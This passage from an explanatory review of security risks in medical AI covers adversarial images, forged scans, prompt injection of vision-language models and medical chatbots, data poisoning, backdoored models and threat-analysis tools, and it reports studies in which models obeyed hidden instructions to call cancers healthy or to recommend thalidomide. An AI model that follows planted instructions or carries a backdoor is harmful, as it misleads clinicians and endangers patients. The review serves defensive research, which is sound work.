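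Even the best of these results would be hard to use in a clinic, where fakes would be very rare. If one mammogram in 10,000 were fake, a radiologist as good as Reader 4 was before training would have a 71 percent chance of catching it, but would also question about 600 of the genuine images. The readers in Pittsburgh were also looking for fakes, which radiologists do not normally do. The first CT trial was closer to normal practice, and the radiologists in it hardly noticed anything.

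The experiment by Zhou and colleagues was in some ways easier for the forger than a real attack would be. They attacked one model, which they had built themselves, using images reduced to roughly half the original height and width. They scored each image separately, whereas a real examination usually includes two views of each breast, and a forger would have to alter both consistently. The readers also had no earlier mammograms or clinical notes, which might expose a forged tumour that was in an unlikely place or had grown implausibly fast. These records would be less useful if the forger had removed a new cancer, because the breast would then look much as it did the year before.

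### Hidden instructions for generative models

Prompt injection requires neither gradients nor a GAN. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes between malicious instructions that the user types directly and those that someone else puts in material the model will read. The second kind is the bigger concern for a device that reads referral letters and scans from outside the hospital.

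In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested four general-purpose models that accept both images and text. The images came from 18 patients with obvious, confirmed cancers and included CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, microscope slides, endoscopy and skin photographs. The researchers asked each model to describe the image, and in the attacks they added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy. They put this instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. The table shows the share of cancers that each model missed.

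| Model | Without an injected instruction | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the text in the images was tiny or so faint that a person would probably overlook it. Such text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14 percent of cancers when the text was faint, compared with 69 percent when it was clear. Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited, and only from the ethical instruction, which cut the attack success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 percent.

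These models missed too many obvious cancers to be useful for diagnosis even without an attack. Newer models have since replaced them but can still be misled. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 short clips of operations and asked, for example, whether there was bleeding or whether a surgical sponge was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 80 percent accuracy on untouched clips. Its accuracy fell to 45 percent with misleading text in the prompt and to 50 percent with a misleading caption throughout the video. The same caption attack reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 65 to 24 percent.

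A caption in a single early frame had less effect, leaving Gemini 2.5 Pro at 71 percent. When Zhang and colleagues made a caption resemble the equipment information that normally appears on a surgical screen, GPT-o4-mini-high detected bleeding in half of the clips that showed bleeding, down from 80 percent. A caption falsely claiming that there was bleeding reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70 to 3 percent.

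Patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice may have nobody to check the answer. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 108 simulated conversations with three small commercial models and inserted hidden instructions into the patient's messages. Some of the instructions cited invented clinical studies in favour of a dangerous drug. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 conversations (94.4 percent), compared with 4 of 108 without an injection. In 75 conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe.

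They then tested three leading models of the time on a single scenario, in which a pregnant woman with nausea asks for help and the hidden text promotes thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but even one such recommendation is a serious error.

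The chatbots were general-purpose commercial products, and the FDA had not authorised any of them as a medical device. A PubMed search for 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that attacked the inputs of an authorised device, although a security company may have published one elsewhere. The experiments on chatbots and laboratory models therefore cannot give a failure rate for devices on the market. An authorised device might have filters, input checks or a narrower task that would stop some of these attacks. It could also share the laboratory models' weakness, which the minimum tests in the FDA's 2025 draft would not reveal.

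### What the attacker must reach and know

The experiments assume very different attackers, which matters more for a threat model than the differences in their success rates.

| Experiment | What the attacker must be able to change | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, invisible changes | The image file, after capture | The model, or a good substitute |
| Finlayson and colleagues, patches | The image file, or possibly the camera | The model, or a good substitute |
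| Han and colleagues | The heart recording, before the model reads it | The model |
| Mirsky and colleagues | The scan, before the radiologist opens it | Similar scans to train a forger, but not the model |
| Zhou and colleagues | The mammogram, before the model reads it | Similar mammograms to train a forger |
| Clusmann and colleagues | Any text or image the model will read | Nothing beyond the wording of the instruction |
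| Lee and colleagues | Messages passing through the patient's browser | Nothing beyond the wording of the instruction |

Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the researchers thought the attack would be difficult on a real device such as a smartphone, because the attacker would need direct access to the heart recording data.

The evidence for access to hospital scans is better. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues secretly connected a small device to a CT scanner's network and were able to intercept and alter scans. The hospital did not encrypt this traffic. The supplier of its image archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, said its customers did not turn on encryption because it was "not common practice". The test dates from 2019 and covered only one hospital, but it supports the FDA's advice that manufacturers should assume a hostile network.

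### Whether the changes survive processing

Technicians take medical images from standard positions and under controlled conditions. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this weakens, in medicine, an argument sceptics have made elsewhere that adversarial inputs matter little in practice. The sceptics' reasoning is that a car's camera sees a road sign from constantly changing distances and angles, so no single change to the sign will fool it for long.

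Compression is also less likely to remove an attacker's changes from medical scans than from ordinary photographs. A typical JPEG discards fine detail, but medical scans are usually uncompressed, as Mirsky and colleagues point out. The mammograms in the Pittsburgh study had 16 bits per pixel, or 65,536 shades of grey. A change of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1 is about 655 shades, so rounding would not erase it.

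Preprocessing could do more to disrupt an attack. Zhou and colleagues shrank their largest mammograms from 4,096 × 3,328 pixels to 1,728 × 1,408, merging five to six original pixels into one. This would average out many of the invisible changes an attacker had made to the full-size image, unless the attacker knew about the shrinking and accounted for it when calculating those changes. In the thyroid experiment, standard preprocessing partly undid one of the two attacks but produced no clear recovery from the other. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that its preprocessing will protect the model, and should test the attack on the whole chain of software.

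Changes made before an image is captured are the least studied. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could stick an adversarial patch on the lens of a retinal camera so that it appears in every photograph. But they added their patches to the image files by computer, so they did not test whether a printed patch would still work when captured through a real lens. For an X-ray, the patch would also have to be made of a material that shows up on X-rays, and a technician might well see it.

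### Whether a clinician would notice

A clinician may notice that the software's answer is wrong even when the change to the image is invisible. If software marks a mammogram with an obvious tumour as clear, a radiologist who looks at the image will see the tumour. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider such attacks fairly easy for an expert to catch and regard forged tissue as the harder test.

Their argument depends on the clinician reading the image independently and carefully. It does not apply to devices that work without a clinician interpreting the image, such as the software for detecting diabetic eye disease that the FDA announced it had authorised in April 2018. The retinal task in the 2018 experiments is close to what that software does. The argument also applies less well to ambiguous cases. Specialists often disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, so if an attacker altered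 only borderline images, a reviewer would have no clear error to find.

### Why not simply alter the report?

An intruder who can change a mammogram inside a hospital can probably also change the written report, or swap the mammogram for a healthy woman's. Either would be much easier than computing an adversarial input. On this view, the experiments demonstrate an attack that nobody would bother to use, and hospitals should concentrate on keeping intruders out.

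Many potential attackers control the input but not the output. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if its own software confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist takes the photograph and can alter it, but has no access to the insurer's computers. The motive is realistic, since a Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. The dermatologist could instead send a photograph of another patient's melanoma, but the insurer could check whether the picture matches earlier ones of the same patient or has been used before. Such checks are possible because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. An invisible change to the patient's own photograph leaves those distinctive features intact.

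In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), an article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues predict that fraudsters will start by swapping images and turn to invisible changes only when insurers learn to catch the swaps. They also point out that some manipulations barely look like fraud. For example, rotating a photograph of a mole to a particular angle can change a model's answer, and a doctor may hold the camera at any angle.

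If someone changes only the report, any doctor who reopens the scan can see that the two do not match, but a scan with forged tissue misleads the software, the radiologist and the surgeon. Invisible changes lack this advantage inside a hospital, because anyone who looks at the scan can still see the tumour. The objection to invisible changes therefore seems largely right for an intruder in the hospital's own network.

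Prompt injection is the clearest case in which an attacker can manipulate a model's input without being able to edit its output directly. Someone who writes a referral letter or supplies an outside scan may be unable to edit the hospital's reports, but their text reaches the model in the normal course of work. The chatbot experiment is less convincing on this point, because malicious code that can rewrite a patient's question in the browser could presumably rewrite the answer too. It still shows that the models follow planted instructions, a finding that also applies to other routes of attack.

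The 2019 *Science* article reported no known sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of the article's authors worked, likewise wrote that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside the laboratory. The article considered whether to wait, since early rules might address the wrong threats and hold back useful software. It argued against delaying vulnerable models until they were robust, on the grounds that this could do more harm than good, and suggested smaller steps such as storing a hash of each image at capture. Waiting also has a drawback, because hospital software changes slowly. As late as 2013, most American hospitals still recorded diagnoses with a coding system from 1978, although its replacement had been available since 1990.

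## Experiments with poisoned training data and altered models

An attacker who alters inputs has to alter every image they want the model to misread. Poisoning the training data or editing the model changes the model itself, so every hospital that installs it gets the changed version. Researchers have done both to language models and to models that read medical images. The main experiments all used research or general-purpose models, not authorised devices.

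### Corrupted labels

The simplest way to poison a dataset is to mislabel its examples. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models, distinguishes this "label flipping" from data injection, where the attacker adds new malicious examples. Researchers measure the damage by comparing the poisoned model with a similar one trained on clean data. A manufacturer that suspects poisoning may have no clean copy of its dataset for this comparison.

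During training, each false label shifts the model slightly towards the wrong answer. Suppose a company has 1,000 mammograms with a similar shadow, and 800 of them show cancer. A well-trained model gives such a shadow a cancer probability of about 0.8. If someone relabels 301 of the cancers as normal before training, only 499 cancer labels remain and the probability falls just below 0.5. Software that flags images above 0.5 then stops flagging this kind of shadow.

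An attacker needs far fewer false labels to harm one small group of patients. If the group supplied 50 of those images, 40 of them cancers, 16 false labels would leave 24 labeled as cancer and lower the group's predicted probability of cancer from 0.80 to 0.48. These figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if the model can tell which women belong to the group and learns about them separately. A real model would also learn from similar images of other women, which would make the attack harder.

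Models can infer a patient's demographic group without being told it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) cites research on models that recognise a patient's race from medical images. It describes a hypothetical insider who poisons a pneumonia model so that it misses cases in certain demographic groups. Hospitals might be slow to investigate because the errors would resemble known disparities in health care. Experiments on this kind of attack seem scarce.

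A poisoned model can pass a test of overall accuracy even if it does much worse on the targeted group. Suppose that 10 of the 200 cancers in the mammography company's test set are in that group. The clean model finds 180 cancers, including 9 in the group. The poisoned model finds only 5 in the group but does equally well elsewhere, so it finds 176 in total, or 88 percent, which is the minimum that the company's retraining plan requires.

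A company that reported results by group would probably notice an attack that made its model miss many cancers in one group. A model that finds 90 percent of cancers would find 5 or fewer out of 10 in only about one test in 600. But an attacker could target a group that the company does not track, such as women scanned on a particular machine.

### Backdoors and their triggers

To plant a backdoor through the training data, the attacker adds a trigger to some images and gives them a label of their choice, such as "normal". The company's software then trains the model f to minimise this sum:

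sum of L(f(x), y) over clean images + sum of L(f(B(x)), t) over poisoned images

L and y are again the loss and the correct label, B(x) is the image with the trigger added, and t is the attacker's label. The model can do well on both parts by classifying ordinary images correctly and predicting t when the trigger is present. Few or no clean images contain the trigger, so the data has little or nothing to contradict this association. But with flipped labels, the false examples have to outweigh correct ones that look similar.

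In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack on a model that reads handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in one corner. When they trained the model to misread one chosen digit as another, its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, but it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99 percent of images with the trigger.

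They also trained a road-sign detector to mistake a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign. It did so for about 90 percent of the altered test images. The detector also misread a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it, so a physical trigger can work through a camera. X-ray technicians already place small lead letters beside the patient to mark left and right, and an unusual letter could act as a similar trigger, but this is conjecture.

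Researchers have since planted backdoors in many kinds of medical imaging model. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes an attack that hides the trigger in an image's frequencies, its mixture of coarse and fine detail. The attack's developers tested it on images of skin lesions and kidney tumours, and on flaws in endoscopy images. *StealthMark* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied backdoors in models that outline structures in scans, although one recent paper found such models highly vulnerable.

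In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested four medical foundation models, two on chest X-rays and two on tissue slides. They adapted each model through prompt learning, which leaves the large model fixed and trains only the learned prompt, a short set of numbers that accompanies the name of each diagnosis. They used 32 training images per class and poisoned 5 percent of them, fewer than two per class on average. The trigger combined a small patch in one corner with noise too faint to see, and they tuned the noise and the prompt together.

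The table shows five of their twelve combinations of model and dataset. The last column gives the success rate of the older BadNets method on the same task.

| Model and images | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success | BadNets attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 51.0% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC chest X-rays | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 28.4% |
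| BioMedCLIP, pneumonia X-rays | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% | 94.2% |
| PLIP, colorectal tissue | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 60.1% |
| QuiltNet, digestive tissue | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% | 51.8% |

On the MIMIC X-rays, the attack lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, which would have revealed it only to someone who knew how accurate a prompt trained without the attack could be. In the other rows, clean accuracy fell by at most 3 points, and in one it rose. Several models were too inaccurate for clinical use even without an attack, so these success rates may not apply to a good commercial product.

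The attack also needed so few images partly because the attacker controlled the training. Khan and colleagues assume the attacker is a dishonest firm that adapts a model for a customer, or someone who posts a tampered prompt online. A hospital employee who could only submit images could not tune the prompt and the noise together.

An attacker who uses this kind of backdoor has to get the trigger into the image when the device is in use. Someone with that much access could attempt an evasion attack instead, but that usually requires calculating a change for each image, or at least designing a patch. The same backdoor trigger works on many images without further calculation.

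### Which poisoning a test set can reveal

Keeping a sequestered test set away from the developers does little to expose a backdoor. If a share r of the test images contains the trigger, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − r) × clean accuracy + r × accuracy on images with the trigger

An ordinary test set contains no images with the trigger, so the company measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker has deliberately preserved. Even a trigger that sometimes occurs naturally would be easy to miss. If one image in 10,000 contained it, a test set of 5,000 images would have about a 39 percent chance of including at least one, and a single extra error would lower the measured accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

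Test images from independent hospitals can reveal other kinds of poisoning. If false labels have made the model worse in general, it will do badly wherever the test labels are correct. Independent images are especially useful when one contractor labelled both the training images and the company's own test images, because a model that learned the contractor's false labels would score well on the company's tests by repeating them. Images from an independent hospital might also expose a model that relies on a mark left by one hospital's scanner.

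Testing at the independent sites would reveal harm to one patient group if the sites treated enough of those patients and the company reported that group's results separately. Adding more sites would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker uses.

### Models altered before the device maker receives them

Training a large model is expensive, so researchers often share the finished parameters. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 case study on breast cancer, says clinical researchers often use such models to extract information from patient records or summarise notes. An attacker can publish a backdoored model or replace a genuine file with one. A device maker could then download the file, find that it performs well on ordinary images, retrain it for its own task and build it into a product.

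A backdoor can survive retraining. Gu and colleagues planted one in a model for American road signs and then retrained the model on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model classified 74.9 percent of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7 percent for a model built from an untampered American one, so a buyer comparing the two on clean images would have picked the tampered model. When the trigger was present, the tampered model's accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the untampered model.

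Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying by 20 the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger. After retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1 percent on signs with the trigger and 68.3 percent on clean signs. In both cases they retrained only the model's final layers, a common shortcut. Retraining the whole network might have weakened the backdoor more.

A tampered component may also work in a model it was not designed for. Khan and colleagues used prompts and triggers made for MedCLIP on BioMedCLIP without changing them. The success rate was within 10 percentage points of that of an attack designed for BioMedCLIP. Attacks transferred much less well from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP, but a company still cannot assume that switching to another foundation model would make a suspect prompt safe.

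An attacker with access to a saved model file can also change the parameters directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers planted false biomedical facts in a language model by altering 1.1 percent of its parameters. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. A digital signature would expose such a change only if the attacker made it after the supplier signed the file. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers another route, fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model more training.

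Some backdoors are harmless. *StealthMark* proposes planting one in a medical model so its owner can later prove who made the model. A device maker that found an unexplained backdoor in a supplier's model would therefore need to learn its purpose before concluding that someone had attacked the supplier.

### One dishonest hospital in federated learning

In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own images. The company averages the resulting parameter changes, applies the average to the model and starts another round. A dishonest hospital could train on poisoned images, or skip the training and send a false update.

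Averaging weakens the attack. If 20 hospitals have equal influence and one tries to raise a parameter by 0.1 while the others leave it unchanged, the average rises by only 0.005. The dishonest hospital could send a change of 2.0 to raise the average by 0.1, but the company might notice or limit an update 20 times the usual size. The hospital could instead keep its updates within the normal range and send a poisoned one every round.

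Gu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on collaborative training in which an attacker poisoned 10 percent of the data and made the model misclassify a chosen class 99 percent of the time. They expected a validation set to expose that attack, because the model did badly on ordinary examples of the class. A backdoor planted during federated training would be harder to find, since the model would fail only when the trigger was present.

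In a thought experiment, Abtahi and colleagues describe a pathology network of 20 to 50 institutions in which one sends poisoned updates and every member's model starts to misclassify rare cancers. They also give an example in which one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 samples, 250 of them poisoned. The poisoned samples would make up 0.025 percent of the combined data, and Abtahi and colleagues say statistical checks would miss them entirely. Someone who could inspect each hospital's data separately would have a better chance of finding them, because they would make up 1.25 percent of that hospital's data, but federated learning does not allow the company to do this.

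### Poisoned text in language models

Developers train language models on text from millions of web pages, so an attacker may not need access to a hospital or a company. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored models, notes that large web datasets are fragmented and some pieces are short-lived. Someone who gains control of a site hosting one piece can change what developers download from it.

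Alber, Yang and colleagues studied medical misinformation in a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, the health system where they work, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular dataset for training language models, by adding false medical text written by AI. Corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output. They also showed how an attacker could hide fake articles in the invisible code of a web page, where a program collecting training data might still pick them up. One example was a made-up study claiming that it was safe to open a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

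With this kind of poisoning, the false information can come up whenever a user asks about the subject, without a secret trigger. The most popular open-source tests of medical language models failed to detect the poisoned models, perhaps because the tests contained too few questions on the targeted topics. The team had more success with a program that checked the model's statements against a database of medical relationships. In a simulation, the program caught 91.9 percent of the malicious content.

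*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), the US health agency AHRQ's summary of the research, likewise warns that a small amount of misinformation could compromise patient safety. TechSpot points out that the result is also relevant to the large amount of false medical information already online, which no attacker has to plant.

Alber and colleagues expressed the poison as a share of the training data, which would imply that an attacker needs more poisoned text as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is true. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random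 through each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the models to write gibberish whenever they saw the trigger.

The measure of success was how much the trigger increased the text's perplexity, or unpredictability. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but attacking them didn't take more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

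Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

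Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, then trained it further on clean text. The backdoor faded, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. They also studied only simple behaviours, and harder ones might need more poisoned examples.

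### Whether a few hundred images would be enough

Abtahi and colleagues apply this finding to medicine, writing that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI regardless of dataset size. Their article combines results from 41 earlier studies with eight hypothetical attack scenarios and contains no new experiments. The success rates come from the earlier studies, many of which used general benchmarks rather than medical data. Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is expert judgement.

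Some of the figures also have weak support. Abtahi and colleagues say that about 200 to 400 poisoned images are enough to attack an imaging model, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million, and they cite the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*. The 2017 version tested attacks on images of digits and road signs, not medical images. It reported that the digit attack still worked when 10 percent of the images were poisoned, which is thousands of digits, and it did not look for a fixed minimum number.

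Their figure for federated learning, a success rate of at least 60 percent with 250 poisoned samples, has a similar problem. They cite a 2023 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues describe the attack in that paper as using 100 poisoned examples against a single text model, and do not mention federated learning.

There are still good reasons to think that a fixed number of poisoned images could be enough to compromise an imaging model. If no clean image contains the trigger, adding more clean images does not contradict what the model has learned about it. Developers also usually train imaging models on the same images several times. Abtahi and colleagues calculate that three to five passes over 250 poisoned images would produce 750 to 1,250 exposures in total. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues used 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples,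 about as many as a medical imaging dataset might contain.

Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues note, and a mammography model may be far smaller than any language model they tested, so it might take more poisoned examples to compromise. The task may also be harder, because an imaging model has to overlook a visible tumour because of a small mark, while a language model can write gibberish without ignoring any evidence. In the comparison by Khan and colleagues, the older BadNets method sometimes did badly on medical images even with 5 percent of the training data poisoned, and its success rate was only 15.1 percent for QuiltNet on colorectal tissue. They used very few training images, though, so a larger dataset with the same share of poison might give a different result.

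Curated data are also harder for an attacker to tamper with. Anyone can publish a web page that might be scraped for training, but an attacker needs an account at a contributing hospital or labelling firm to add mammograms to a company's collection. Someone may also look at each image before the company uses it.

Whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images or a fixed share of the data matters less when the dataset is small. In the earlier example of 20,000 retraining mammograms from 20 hospitals, 250 images are 1.25 percent of the total, and one employee could plausibly supply them. If the attack needed 10 percent, the attacker would have to poison 2,000 images, as many as two average hospitals contribute.

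Researchers could settle much of this by adding the same 250 poisoned mammograms to datasets of 5,000 to 500,000 clean ones and training a model on each. Until then, it would be sensible for manufacturers to plan for an attack with a few hundred images, because the evidence does not rule it out and a single insider could plant that many.

### The chance that an audit finds the poison

Suppose a company has 100,000 training images, 250 of them poisoned, and an expert checks 500 chosen at random. Each image has a 0.25 percent chance of being poisoned, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

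1 − (1 − 0.0025)^500 ≈ 0.71

The expert still has to recognise the poisoned image. A cancer labelled as normal might be obvious, particularly if there is a biopsy result, but a faint trigger would be much harder to see. An attacker might add the trigger only to normal mammograms, so that every label is correct, though training would then push the model less strongly to rely on the trigger.

The table shows how the expert's skill affects the audit. A 30 percent chance of recognition is about what the weakest radiologist in the Pittsburgh experiment achieved with forged mammograms before training.

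| Chance of recognising a poisoned image | Chance that checking 500 images finds one | Images to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | about 1,200 |
| 30% | 31% | about 4,000 |
| 10% | 12% | about 12,000 |

If the same 250 images were in a dataset of a million, an expert who checked 500 images at random and recognized every poisoned one would have only a 12 percent chance of finding any. If an attacker needs no more poisoned images as the dataset grows, random checks of the same size become less and less likely to find one.

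A company is more likely to find poisoned images if it has reason to suspect a particular source. If all 250 poisoned images came from a hospital that supplied 5,000, checking 100 of that hospital's images would include at least one poisoned image more than 99 percent of the time. If the company had no reason to suspect a particular hospital, dividing 500 checks evenly among 20 hospitals that each supplied 5,000 images would be no better than choosing 500 images at random from the whole dataset.

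One wrong label would not prove that anyone had attacked the company. If experts honestly disagreed about 5 percent of the images, a check of 500 would find about 25 disputed labels, with perhaps one or two poisoned images among them. The company would have to look for a pattern, such as many disputed labels from the same account, which it could do only if it had recorded who supplied and labelled each image.

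## Studies of authorised devices, their public summaries and incident reports

Few outsiders can obtain an authorised device's model, which is one reason the main experiments with altered inputs and poisoned data used research or general-purpose models. Most studies of authorised devices have instead traced how false data could reach a device, examined the public summaries, or analysed reports of faults and injuries.

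### Tracing a false glucose reading

An attack on an AI-enabled device may start in other equipment. Mitra and colleagues look for such attacks using System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), which adapts a method from safety engineering. The analyst draws the whole system, including the people in it, as a set of controllers that send commands and receive information. The analyst then asks when each command would be dangerous and how someone could deliberately cause that situation.

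Take a system for managing diabetes. A meter measures the patient's blood glucose and sends the reading to a phone, which passes it to a model in the cloud. The model calculates an insulin dose and sends it back to the phone, and the patient injects the dose or a pump delivers it. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, divide STPA-Sec into five steps, which for this system could go as follows:

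1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, such as the patient's death.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them, such as dangerously low blood sugar.
3. List the control actions, above all the delivery of insulin.
4. Work out when a control action would be unsafe. A dose that is right for a patient with high glucose could badly harm the same patient an hour later.
5. Set constraints that keep the system out of that state. For example, the model should not calculate a dose from a reading whose source it cannot verify.

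A simple dosing rule shows why the fourth step matters, though the numbers here are invented and real products use more complicated rules. Suppose the patient's target is 110 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, and one unit of insulin lowers the level by 30. For a reading of 170, the rule gives (170 − 110) / 30 = 2 units. If the reading is false and the true level is 110, two units will lower it to about 50, and doctors generally consider anything below 70 too low. A test of the model's accuracy would not detect the problem because the calculation was correct, and a reading of 170 is too common to look suspicious.

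The analyst therefore has to look at everything the reading passes through. For the insulin app d-Nav, Mitra and colleagues found that known vulnerabilities might exist in a compatible glucose meter, in three of the connections between the meter, the phone and the cloud, and in the phone's operating system. Their worked scenario also assumes that the patient's home router has a known, unpatched flaw. All of these are outside the model, and the app's maker does not control most of them.

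Hallajiyan and colleagues argue that medical AI differs from cars and industrial equipment, where one manufacturer usually designs both the device and its cloud software. With medical AI, patients or hospitals often assemble the final system from parts they buy, and one app may work with several brands of meter that have different weaknesses. The manufacturer therefore cannot know in advance exactly which system it has to protect, but it can limit which meters it supports or warn customers about the weak ones.

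### Fifteen devices judged from documents

Mitra and colleagues examined 15 authorised devices by hand and judged 11 of them open to false data injection. For each device, they looked for a published attack on a similar type of model and for weak points in the equipment that supplies its data. For a mammography program, the weak point was an image archive server; for an endoscopy device, it was the camera; and for a program that checks the retina, it was the computer sold with the camera. For the other four, they list only a general connection, such as Bluetooth or the internet, and no specific known flaw, which is probably why those devices are not among the 11.

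Nobody fed false data to any of the 15 devices. The researchers also had to guess the type of model used in at least seven of them, because manufacturers often do not disclose it. If they guessed a neural network and the product uses something else, the published attack may not apply. A known flaw in a type of camera does not show that a particular hospital has left it unpatched, or that someone who controlled the camera could produce an image that makes the model give a wrong result.

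These doubts matter less for the diabetes products than for the ones that read images. To fool an image model, an attacker has to find a change that works on that model, but a false glucose reading would mislead almost any model that calculates a dose from it. For an insulin app, the main uncertainty is whether an attacker could get a false reading into the system.

The result is also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose 15 devices from various specialties, a small share of the more than 1,600 on the FDA's list. The four devices outside the 11 are not necessarily safe, since someone may have found a flaw in their connected equipment after the analysis.

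### Automating the analysis

An STPA-Sec analysis takes a lot of time and requires knowledge of medicine, machine learning and network security. Hallajiyan and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Mitra's, built SAMD to automate much of it. The tool reads a device's documents and lists the technologies they mention, such as operating systems and software libraries. It then searches a public database for the ten most recent vulnerabilities in each technology, and a language model picks out those that could let someone feed the device false data. The language model then writes a scenario of how an attack might unfold and what it would do to the patient.

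The researchers tried SAMD on five authorised devices.

| Device | Purpose | Vulnerabilities the tool selected | Confirmed as relevant by the researchers | Scenarios graded correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos for fertility treatment | 1 | 1 | 100% |
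| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

SAMD selected 57 of 165 vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed 36 of them, a precision of 63.2 percent. A security team would have to discard more than a third of what the tool flagged, which is acceptable in a first search if it misses little. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 rejected vulnerabilities and found no mistakes, but if ten of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have missed all ten about 9 percent of the time. SAMD also ignores older flaws once a technology has ten newer ones, although hospitals often keep old equipment.

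Hallajiyan and colleagues report that the attack scenarios were 95.3 percent accurate. This figure averages the five scores in the last column, so the single scenario for the embryo software counts as much as all 17 for IDx-DR. Counting each scenario equally gives 32 correct out of 36, or about 89 percent.

Two other language models graded the scenarios for consistency with the description of the device and the known vulnerability, and a scenario passed only if both accepted every step. People reviewed only five scenarios in detail, when the team was choosing which language model to use. Nobody carried out any of the attacks, so the score shows that the scenarios are plausible on paper but not that they would work.

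SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents it analysed. But these public documents omit many details, and none of the five sets mentioned the device's firmware, the built-in software that runs its hardware. A manufacturer could get a more complete answer by giving the tool its full design files. The researchers recommend that a person review the results in either case.

### Security in the public summaries

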